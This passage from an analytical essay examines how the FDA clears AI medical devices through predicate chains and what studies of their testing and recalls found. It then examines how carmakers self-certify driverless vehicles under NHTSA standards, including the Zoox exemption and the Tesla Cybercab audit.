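OsteoDetect was the direct predicate of three devices. One of them, FractureDetect, also looks for broken bones, but the other two, Transpara and PowerLook Tomo Detection, look for breast cancer. Transpara then became the most common predicate for later CADe/x devices, and Youssef and colleagues traced eight breast devices and one prostate cancer device to it. On another branch, the fracture detector BoneView became the predicate for software that looks for a collapsed lung.

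"Creep" is a slightly misleading word for this chain, because the change from bones to breasts happened in a single link, between OsteoDetect and Transpara. Later breast cancer detectors could then name Transpara as their predicate and match it well. Someone who checked only those later links would find nothing odd, even though the chain goes back to a wrist fracture detector.

Youssef and colleagues found that six of the eight CADx devices and four of the CADe/x devices did not match their named predicates in clinical function. That is ten of either 25 or 26 devices, because they count 17 CADe/x devices in their results and 18 in their discussion.

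### The case for broad categories

The FDA can reply that it never reserved OsteoDetect's category for fractures. The category's definition, 21 CFR 892.2090, covers software for finding and characterising "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings" on medical images (reproduced with the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *OsteoDetect*, 2018). A breast cancer detector fits that wording as well as a fracture detector does.

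The classification applied from 24 May 2018, the day the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, but the agency did not publish it in the Federal Register until June 2025 (FDA, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis*, 2025).

The FDA still distinguishes the two uses within the category. Its *Product Classification* database lists software that looks for possible cancers under product code QDQ, while software that looks for fractures has a separate code, QBS. The step from OsteoDetect to Transpara therefore changes the product code, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose as a sign of possible creep. In this case, the regulation allows the change.

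The category's special controls, like those for cancer-diagnosis software, require separate test results for each device and evidence that it improves its users' performance. If later makers could rely on OsteoDetect's results instead, the broad definition would be hard to defend.

Imagen tested OsteoDetect alone on 1,000 wrist X-rays, and it found 92.1% of fractures. In a second test, 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software, and the share of fractures they found rose from 74.7% without it to 80.3% with it. The images in both tests came from a single site, which is a weakness, but they were at least images of wrists. FractureDetect covers 12 parts of the body. Its maker ran a new test on 11,970 X-rays and reported that the software found 95.1% of fractures, according to Innolitics. These tests measured fracture detection, so their results would not help a company show that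 its software finds tumours.

The requirement to help doctors also limits the drift in the invented example, because doctors working without software are a standard of comparison outside the chain. A reader that had fallen from 90% to 80% would still have to find cases that doctors miss. But the limit is loose. If one device raised doctors' detection rate from 74.7% to 80.3% and its successor raised it only to 77%, both would have improved the doctors' performance. Reviewers would have to detect the difference by comparing the successor with its predicate.

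### Where the defence is weaker

The same defence doesn't work as well for the devices that descend from QuantX. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the regulation that the FDA created for QuantX is titled *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. Two of the devices that named QuantX as their predicate fit that title easily, since one assesses the prostate on MRI scans and the other lung nodules on CT scans. A third, Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, fits less easily because it reads CT scans of the brain for signs of stroke.

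A generation later, the maker of EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound, named Koios DS for Breast as the device's predicate. Koios also uses ultrasound, but to assess breast lesions. Heart disease is not a cancer, so EchoGo Pro moved outside the category's own description and not just to another organ within it. This makes the link better evidence of creep than the step from OsteoDetect to Transpara. EchoGo Pro's maker may still have tested it thoroughly on heart patients.

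Youssef and colleagues found no mismatches among the other 73 devices. All six CADe devices traced back to RapidScreen RS-2000, and all analyzed chest images, mainly to find lung nodules. All 67 triage devices traced back to software from the company Viz.ai. By the study's count, mismatches affected only about a tenth of the 98 devices.

*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a 2026 study of devices for intensive care, also found that large differences between a device and its predicate were uncommon. Most of the 24 devices cleared through 510(k) differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as using a different model or adding health records as an input. Three had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

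However, the clean result for triage devices depends on what counts as a mismatch. Viz.ai's original software looked for blocked arteries in the brain, and only 31 of the 67 triage devices deal with the brain. Youssef and colleagues treated sorting urgent cases as the common function, regardless of the organ, but for CADe/x devices they counted a change from bone to breast as a change of function.

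Judging triage devices by organ would have revealed many more mismatches, while judging CADe/x devices by general function would have removed most of the mismatches in that group. FDA reviewers face the same choice between narrow and broad definitions when they decide whether two devices have the same intended use, and a broader definition makes longer chains possible.

Testing each device on its own task removes much of the danger if the test is well designed. For OsteoDetect, three hand surgeons supplied the correct answers by examining the X-rays. For a cancer detector, a biopsy is usually a better source. The special controls for their shared category require appropriate measures of accuracy but don't specify how to establish the correct answers, and could hardly do so for every disease the category covers. The broader the category, the more its safety depends on the company and the FDA's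 reviewers choosing a suitable method for each device.

Outsiders can seldom check that choice. Youssef and colleagues found that 56 of the 98 public summaries gave no information about how the maker had determined the correct answers, and another 27 referred to expert judgement without giving the experts' qualifications. AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* reports the researcher William Lotter's view that less information becomes public further along a chain, when makers modify a device and submit later 510(k)s.

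## What studies of cleared AI devices found

The public can see the FDA's list of AI devices, the public summaries, and the records of recalls and reported problems, but not what companies submit to the agency. Six studies published in 2025 and 2026 used this material to examine how makers had tested their devices and what went wrong after sale. All six started from the same list at different dates, so any agreement between them is partly due to counting the same devices.

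### What the summaries reveal about testing

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public information on all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. They looked for clinical performance studies, which test how well a device works in a clinical setting. The summaries reported such a study for 505 devices (55.9%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%). For the other 180 (19.9%), the summaries did not indicate whether one had been done.

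Many of the 505 studies were limited. At least 193 were retrospective, using data collected earlier for other reasons. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. For the remaining 259, the summary did not describe the design. Only 145 of the 505 reported data by sex, and 117 by age.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps among 691 devices authorised by July 2023. Summaries gave the number of test sites for only 127 devices (18.4%), with a median of four sites. Only 60 summaries (8.7%) reported any check for differences between patient groups. That share rose from 2.5% for devices authorised before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, but the share reporting the results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

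A company may have done testing that its summary doesn't mention, since summaries omit much of what the FDA sees. But the summaries for the 218 devices state that the company did no clinical study. The FDA accepted other evidence for these devices, such as laboratory tests.

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 399 ultrasound, CT, MRI and other imaging systems among the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. AI in these systems typically reduces noise, positions the patient or takes measurements, and does not usually give a diagnosis. Laboratory tests can answer many, but not all, of the questions about such functions. For example, a network trained to remove noise could also remove a faint tumour, and tests on images without faint tumours would not reveal the problem.

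### Three devices tested on patient outcomes

An accurate device does not necessarily help patients, because doctors may ignore it or may find a disease earlier without being able to treat it better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for evidence that any of the AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 benefited patients (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and then searched for results and publications.

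Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to registered trials. Of those 34, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure for 28 devices, and a measure of process, such as workflow, for three. For the remaining three, it was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology had three registered trials for 1,059 devices, and cardiology had 12 for 126.

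The trials were also small. Twenty-five of the 34 had fewer than 500 participants, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

The figure of 34 is too low. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies among only 903 devices, and Lin and colleagues found prospective data for 53 of 691 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues' method misses any trial whose registration number is not on the summary page. Summaries are written for clearance, so they don't include trials that began later, when a company or hospital might well study patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

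Even a complete count would need a comparison, and the study had no group of non-AI devices. The researchers note that evidence is often limited for those too. It is also unclear how many of the 1,357 devices need an outcome trial. A trial makes sense for software that moves stroke patients up the queue, since its purpose is faster treatment, but less sense for software that takes heart measurements a little faster. The study does show that hospitals can rarely find public evidence in the FDA's records that a cleared AI device improves patients' health.

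The paper also describes two well-known failures, but it cites no record that the FDA cleared either product, so neither can count as evidence about 510(k). The Epic Sepsis Model, used by more than half of US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. IBM's Watson for Oncology agreed with clinical decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark, and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. Abulibdeh and colleagues state that the FDA had cleared Watson, but the two works they cite for its results are studies of its agreement with doctors.

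Watson's low agreement with Chinese or Danish doctors could mean that Watson gave bad advice or that those doctors follow different guidelines.

### How often makers recall AI devices

FDA regulations define a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the laws the agency enforces. Companies usually start recalls voluntarily. The FDA grades recalls by the harm the fault could cause, from class I, the most serious, to class III.

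Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for their 2025 paper, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%). The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gave 182 events, an average of three per recalled device. Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance.

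The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not of recalled devices, and a single device can have many recalls. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that 6% of devices had recalls and that "nearly half of those" came in the first year, which could be misread to mean that almost half of the recalled devices were recalled in their first year. Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls one year after clearance, so only about 3.4%, or roughly 30 devices, had a recall in their first year.

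The first year seems to be the riskiest. The recall-free share fell by 3.4 percentage points in that year, 3.1 points over the next two years together, and 1.7 points over the two after that. This could be because testing before sale missed some faults that ordinary use soon exposed, or because makers were still fixing early production problems.

Lee and colleagues add that the share of early recalls was about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Their source is *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), a study of 28,246 devices cleared between 2008 and 2017. Its text gives the probability of recall at nine years (12.6%) but not the share recalled in the first year, so the claim of a doubling is hard to check.

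The recall rate for AI devices, 6.3%, was not unusually high. Dubin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 10.7% of all 510(k) devices in their study and 16.1% of radiology devices, the group that includes most AI devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, a 2026 study, reports a rate of 11.4% for 45,182 devices from other specialties cleared between 2008 and 2023. However, many of the AI devices were new and had had less time to be recalled. A fair comparison would follow AI and non-AI devices of the same type for the same number of years.

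### Does a missing study predict a recall?

Lee and colleagues found that AI devices with no reported validation were more likely to be recalled, as we would expect if weak testing lets faulty devices through. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for these devices as for those with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if makers recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, this ratio would mean that they recalled about 10% of the others.

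Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty, but apparently not for whether a device contained hardware. Scanners and monitors can fail in ways that software alone cannot. The lack of adjustment for hardware may also help explain why they found that the odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for the products of publicly traded companies. They suggest that investor pressure may lead those companies to launch too soon, but large equipment makers also sell many of the scanners. According to Alshahrani, seven of these makers, including GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, account for 72% of the imaging systems on the FDA's list.

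Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues but took hardware into account. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices.

| Group of devices | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
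| Summary doesn't say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

The raw recall rates don't show whether clinical studies reduce recalls. In the first two rows, the rate is three times as high for devices without a study, but the last two rows suggest that hardware could explain the gap. Hardware alone would produce the same gap if about 124 of the 218 devices without a study contained it, but only about 24 of the 505 with a study did. That split is extreme, but the totals in the table allow it, and Ren and colleagues don't report the real one.

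Holding the other factors constant, the statistical model estimated a hazard ratio of 4.45 for devices that combined software with hardware, meaning that they were recalled at more than four times the rate of software alone. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 1.92 to 10.66. For devices whose summaries didn't say whether there had been a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so this result is compatible with no effect, a modest reduction in risk, or a large increase.

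Ren and colleagues nevertheless report that missing information raised the risk of recall. They had decided in advance to count any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk, a looser standard than requiring the 95% interval to exclude 1. The model's estimates also point to a small difference for devices that definitely had no study. The estimated one-year risk for a typical combined device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide and overlapping intervals.

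The model may also understate the value of testing because it adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after sale, such as software faults or user errors. If weak testing causes those problems, and the problems cause recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 candidate factors, they could not have built a much better model. Better-tested devices may well have fewer recalls, but the effect of testing is probably smaller than the difference in raw recall rates.

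### What the recalls were about

A high recall rate would be evidence about learned behaviour only if faults in learned behaviour caused the recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by the root cause in the FDA's records. Software design was the most common cause, with 68 recalls (42%). Companies were still investigating another 37 (23%). Device design accounted for 13, process design for 11, and process control, which concerns manufacturing, for 11.

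Software design also caused 32% of recalls in a broader group of software-related devices, and 7% of recalls among 510(k) devices generally. AI devices therefore look much like other software in this respect, though design faults caused a somewhat larger share of their recalls. Changes to a device, its parts or its labelling caused 7% of the AI recalls, compared with 5% in each of the other two groups.

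The software design category can include both an error that displays the wrong patient's scan and a model that misses tumours. None of the root causes that Chen and colleagues list refers to training data or to the accuracy of a trained model, so the records don't show whether a fault came from a model's training or from an ordinary programming error.

Lin and colleagues' short descriptions of the recalls of 40 devices are more informative. Some recalls were for mechanical faults, including a locking mechanism that prevented scanning, a probe handle that could crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Others were for ordinary software faults, such as images that appeared flipped or a program that could bring up another patient during a comparison of scans. One product was recalled for low sensitivity, meaning it missed too many cases, which could be a fault in what a model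 had learned. A few descriptions, such as "incorrect measurements", are too brief to classify.

Lee and colleagues classed 109 of their 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors. Such errors may come from a model's learned behaviour, but also from a faulty chemical in a blood test or a flipped X-ray.

Problems with use were also common. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of such problems. They suggest that the problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the one it was designed for. If so, some of these recalls reflect the limits of what a model learned, though others may only reflect unclear instructions.

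The opposite error is probably more serious, because a learned fault can do harm without causing a recall. The hypothetical image reader, which is weak on one type of machine, doesn't crash or display the wrong patient. When it misses a case, the miss looks like one any reader might make, and the doctor may not learn of it for months. Nobody would have a reason to report a malfunction unless somebody collected the missed cases and sorted them by type of machine.

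Adverse event reports have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for 36 AI devices, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Alshahrani notes that Babic and colleagues, in an earlier analysis of 943 such reports, found that many reflected user error and that key details, such as where the event took place, were missing. People are more likely to notice and report a device that stops working than one that makes slightly too many errors.

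Recalls are a poor measure of harm, even where a fault is obvious. Dubin and colleagues point out that DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant had only a class II recall, yet it did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a class I recall. Bayer withdrew its Essure sterilisation device from the market without a formal recall, despite major safety concerns. Companies can also correct software through routine updates that they don't label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count.

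### Would a stricter route have done better?

None of these findings shows that the 510(k) route itself is at fault, because so few AI devices took any other route. In Windecker and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 42 of 877 devices cleared under 510(k), none of the 22 that came through De Novo, and one of the two with PMA. If De Novo devices had the same 4.8% recall risk as 510(k) devices, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing no recalls among 22.

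Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo products had opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices under 510(k). One of them, software that alerts stroke teams to a possible blocked artery, led to 85 later clearances. The later devices share the De Novo products' special controls, so some requirements of De Novo, the stricter route, also apply to them.

Larger numbers alone would not solve the problem. Dubin and colleagues found that, among medical devices in general, those with PMA had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of those cleared under 510(k), and 7.3 times the hazard of a class I recall. PMA devices are riskier to begin with, and companies and regulators watch them more closely after sale, so the difference does not show that PMA review is worse or that comparison with a predicate works well.

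It would be more useful to compare recall rates for AI devices whose predicates contained AI with rates for similar AI devices whose predicates did not. This would test whether starting from a non-AI product makes faults more likely. The six studies don't report recall rates this way, although the lineage studies show that the predicates can often be identified.

R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, an AI device that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, went through the stricter route. The FDA granted it premarket approval (PMA) in 1998, as reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). Radiologists first read the images as usual, then switched on the software and looked again at whatever it had marked. According to the FDA (1998), studies showed that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers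 to almost 88. The company's clinical studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and an expert advisory panel recommended approval.

This was a far more demanding review than most AI devices receive today, but the results in ordinary practice were disappointing. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues, 2015) covered the screening of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. According to The ASCO Post, an oncology newspaper, 271 radiologists at 66 sites read 495,818 mammograms with detection software and 129,807 without it.

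Radiologists did no better overall with computer-aided detection software. With it, they found 85.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.6% of women without cancer. Without it, the figures were 87.3% and 91.4%. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, a later paper on training radiologists, quotes these figures. The one gain was a higher detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer. Accuracy also did not improve within various subgroups of women, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

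The study is a limited test of the 1998 approval. Lehman and colleagues observed ordinary practice and did not assign the software at random, so the radiologists who used it may have differed from those who didn't. They also studied digital mammograms, while the FDA had approved the original ImageChecker for digitised film. Even so, mammography detection software still needed PMA throughout the study period, so the products in use should all have gone through that stricter review.

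An earlier experiment suggests how a device can test well but disappoint in practice. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without software. The cancers were hard to spot, because every set had originally been read as normal. With the software, the radiologists found cancer in 42.1% of their readings of women who had it, up from 32.2%. But they also called back 23.9% of healthy women, up from 16.9%.

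The first result alone would make the software look excellent, but among 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, the same changes would mean finding about half an extra cancer and calling back about 70 more healthy women. Real screening rates would differ because the cases studied were unusually hard. A 2008 pooled analysis of ten screening studies found the same imbalance. According to AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, the software significantly increased the share of women called back without significantly improving cancer detection. Lehman told the site that the technology was "a story of getting ahead of ourselves".

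Premarket approval (PMA) therefore did not guarantee a useful product. The FDA asked for and received a good deal of clinical evidence, but that evidence did not predict how much the software would help radiologists in everyday screening. One case can't show that PMA is generally no better than 510(k), and the FDA may have asked for less in 1998 than it would today. But this case suggests that moving AI devices to a stricter route would help only if the tests resembled ordinary use, or if someone checked the devices' results after they were sold.

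Lehman and colleagues had found that mammography detection software did not help radiologists, but recall and adverse event records did not show this problem. When the FDA proposed in 2018 to move the software out of class III, it noted very few recalls and no adverse event reports in ten years, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Paving the way for product authorization* (2018). The agency took this as a reason to regulate the software like similar products already in class II. The change became final in January 2020 with the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), and the software's makers can now use the 510(k) route.

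## How carmakers certify self-driving vehicles under standards written for human drivers

The FDA usually reviews an AI medical device before its maker can sell it, even if the review has gaps. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), so a self-driving car can go on sale without a similar review.

The arrangement dates from the Safety Act of 1966, which created NHTSA and required it to set minimum standards for vehicle performance. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* of December 2025, NHTSA explained that a performance standard specifies what a vehicle must achieve and lets the maker choose how. A company can therefore certify an unusual design as easily as a familiar one, as long as the design meets the standard.

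### From standard to sale

In its December 2020 notice on test procedures, NHTSA described how the system works:

1. NHTSA writes a standard. By law it has to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. In practice, measuring instruments decide whether a car passes, and different laboratories should get the same result. For example, one standard limits how far the chest of a belted crash-test dummy may compress in a crash at up to 35 mph.
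2. The maker satisfies itself that the vehicle complies. It doesn't have to run NHTSA's test, or any physical test. It can rely on simulation or engineering analysis, provided that it takes reasonable care.
3. The maker attaches a label certifying the vehicle and sells it. It then bears responsibility for compliance with every applicable standard in force on the day it built the vehicle.
4. NHTSA may buy the vehicle and test it by its published procedures. If a vehicle fails, the maker must stop selling it, notify the owners and fix it free of charge. Having taken reasonable care may spare the maker a fine, but not the repairs.

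The standard of reasonable care depends partly on the maker's resources, so NHTSA might expect less of a small company than of a large one.

A 510(k) submission at least puts a file in front of a reviewer and leaves a public summary behind. Self-certification normally produces neither.

### What the standards measure

The standards cover equipment, such as brakes, lights, displays, windows, tyres and airbags. Some also cover how a car moves, but they leave out the decisions a driver makes. In the test for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, a machine turns the steering wheel sharply through a fixed pattern, and the standard limits how far the car may spin or slide. The test does not assess whether a driver should have made the manoeuvre.

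The brake standard also doesn't test how quickly a car's software recognises a hazard. Suppose two driverless cars travelling at 100 km/h have identical brakes. Both stop 65 metres after the brakes come on, so they get the same result in a stopping-distance test. If the software in one car recognises a pedestrian one second later than the software in the other, that car needs about 93 metres to stop, because it travels about 28 metres in the extra second.

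*An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026), written by the office's acting head at the time, lists driver licensing and traffic law as state matters, and safety standards and vehicle defects as federal ones. States test new drivers before letting them drive alone. There is no equivalent federal test for software that takes over the driving, although some states require a permit before a company can test or deploy driverless cars.

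No federal standard in force in December 2026 tests how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. NHTSA asked the public how it might define and measure this in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), but did not announce that it was starting work on a standard until 10 March 2026. Its progress report of 31 July, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), mentions no published proposal. A new standard normally takes effect at least 180 days after NHTSA issues it, so even one issued that day would ordinarily not have applied until late January 2027.

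The federal standard closest to a test of driving is the automatic emergency braking standard that NHTSA issued in 2024, which includes track tests of whether a car brakes for a vehicle or pedestrian in its path. As issued, it gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. It covers emergency stops, a small part of driving.

### The 2016 letter to Google

In late 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the standards would apply to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver of such a car, since no occupant could drive it.

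This limited concession helped with standards that mention a driver, because the company could read "driver" as the software. It did not lead NHTSA to test the software's driving, because the standards had never included a test of human drivers.

In the letter, NHTSA also told Google that a company could not certify a vehicle unless the agency could run its own test on it. The stability control test uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, so a car without a steering wheel could not pass, however stable it was. Some companies went on certifying vehicles that NHTSA could not test exactly as its procedures required, while others did not.

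In the 2020 notice, NHTSA withdrew that restriction. It concluded that the letter had misread the law and departed from the agency's decades-old position without acknowledging the change. A carmaker may now certify a car that NHTSA cannot test in the usual way, for example by simulating the stability test or by using another device to steer the car through it.

NHTSA distinguished between tests that need a control to be carried out and standards that require the control itself. The brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires a foot control for the brakes, so a company that leaves out the pedal cannot comply by showing that its car stops quickly. It must obtain an exemption or wait for NHTSA to change the standard.

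### The same software in two vehicles

Suppose a company trains one driving system and installs it in two vehicles. One is an ordinary family car with a steering wheel, pedals and added sensors. The company designed the other from scratch without a steering wheel or pedals. The software behaves identically in both, including a tendency to brake late for people in wheelchairs.

The family car needs no federal approval as long as the conversion leaves the required safety equipment working. The other vehicle can't go into commercial service without an exemption. In the flow chart of the process in Balk's slides, the first decision point is whether the vehicle complies with the standards. A compliant vehicle moves on to state requirements and federal reporting rules. A noncompliant vehicle needs an exemption if the company wants to sell it or operate it commercially. None of the decision points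 concerns how the system drives.

Cars therefore have a novelty test of sorts, but missing hardware triggers it. The wheelchair problem does not trigger it in either vehicle, though the problem is equally serious in both.

Certification is easier for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026), Waymo has relied on converted cars with a steering wheel and brakes. Its rival Zoox, which Amazon owns, has faced the harder case for years because it builds a shuttle with no controls for a human driver.

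### The exemption and its test of equal safety

In July 2022, Zoox announced that it had certified its shuttle as compliant. NHTSA regarded the company as an outlier for not seeking an exemption, and that September ordered it to explain the basis for its certification. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), the two disagreed for about two years before Zoox changed its approach.

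In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox a demonstration exemption and closed the inquiry. This kind of exemption is for purposes such as research and demonstrations, and until that year NHTSA had given it only to imported vehicles. Zoox could carry members of the public but could not charge them.

To charge fares, Zoox needed a general exemption, known as a Part 555 exemption after the regulation that governs it. NHTSA has to publish the application, invite comments and publish its decision. It must find that the exemption serves the public interest and is consistent with the Safety Act, and that the application meets at least one of four grounds:

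- Complying would cause the maker substantial economic hardship, and it has tried to comply in good faith.
- The exemption would help to develop or try out a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
- It would help to develop or try out a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing safety.
- Complying would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet the standards.

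Zoox relied on the last of these when it applied on 22 August 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, lighting, rear visibility and crash protection. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, the legal maximum.

The test of equal overall safety is another form of approval by comparison. The new vehicle doesn't have to match a compliant one item by item, so a strength in one respect can offset a weakness in another. If "overall" covers only the vehicle's equipment, NHTSA can decide by comparing brakes, lamps and airbags. But if it covers how often the vehicle is likely to crash, NHTSA also has to consider the driving software, which probably counts for more than the rest.

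NHTSA appears to have treated whether Zoox's shuttle was as safe as a compliant vehicle and how well its driving system drives as separate questions. According to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), the notice that opened the application to comment, Zoox described what its driving system could do, and the agency asked for more information about it. After the decision, the NHTSA administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the shuttle's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle. He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately", as Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported. His second remark suggests that the finding of equal safety had not settled how well the system drives.

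NHTSA attached conditions to the exemption to address the remaining doubt. Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and it operates under an "operational authorization", a set of terms that NHTSA can change without reopening the exemption. Any terms the agency set used to be fixed for the life of the vehicles. It now argues that fixed terms are a poor fit for driving systems, because a small, slow service in one district can grow into something quite different. The new arrangement gives NHTSA some control over where and how Zoox's vehicles operate, but the agency has no such arrangement with a company that puts the same software in a converted car.

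In July 2026, NHTSA also published interim guidance for applicants on the information that would help it judge each of the four grounds, with a section on vehicles that have an ADS. Its main aim was to reduce the repeated requests for information that had slowed earlier applications. Clearer expectations should help companies and could also lead NHTSA to consider driving evidence more consistently, but the guidance does not set a standard that a system must meet.

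### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned, certifying that its Cybercab meets every applicable standard even though the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

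The order that followed on 10 September contained 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. One concerned the brake standard's requirement for a foot control. Others covered mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential.

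As of early November, nobody outside Tesla and the government could examine Tesla's argument. Under NHTSA's 2020 interpretation of the brake standard, a car with no brake pedal can't be certified. Tesla would have to show that the pedal requirement doesn't apply to the Cybercab, that something in the car satisfies it, or that NHTSA was wrong in 2020. If Tesla succeeds, it will have no annual production limit, while Zoox remains limited to 2,500 vehicles.

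| | Waymo's converted cars | Zoox shuttle | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for a human driver | Yes | No | None permanently attached |
| Federal route | Self-certification | Exemption from parts of eight standards | Self-certification, under audit |
| Federal limit on numbers | None | 2,500 a year | None if the certification stands |
| Federal approval before paid rides | None | Yes, after public comment | None |

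The audit could force Tesla to stop selling rides in the Cybercab, but the questions Rivers describes are about equipment, such as the brake pedal, so the outcome may not reflect how well the car drives itself.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA's research on removing these obstacles started in 2017, long before the Cybercab appeared. It examined 81 standards for wording and tests that would cause problems for a vehicle with no driver, such as a reference to the driver's seat or a test that needs someone to press a pedal. The aim was to find "safety-neutral" translations, meaning new wording that kept the same level of safety. NHTSA published the results in four volumes, the last in December 2025.

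The researchers could translate only requirements that the standards contained. They could work out how to measure stopping distance without a pedal because one standard already limited stopping distance, but the standards had no requirement for judging a gap in traffic.

The first rule changes concerned crash protection. In March 2022 NHTSA exempted vehicles that carry no people, such as delivery robots, from standards on protecting occupants. It also defined "manually operated driving controls", the term on which the later proposals depend. In 2026 it moved on to the equipment that drivers use:

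| Standard | Subject | Change for ADS vehicles without manual controls | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Gear display | No display required | Proposed in March |
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting and wipers | Standards no longer apply | Proposed in March |
| 110 | Tyre information label | Goes on the left if there is no driver's side | Proposed in April |
| 135 | Brakes | No hand or foot control; same stopping distances, measured another way | Proposed in June |
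| 108 | Lighting | Rules that depend on a driver or manual controls | Announced, but not proposed by the end of July |

On 30 July NHTSA announced that it also intended to revise the standards on displays, rear visibility, stability control and occupant protection. Vehicles that keep manual controls would still have to meet every existing requirement, even if they have an automated driving system.

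### The case for the changes

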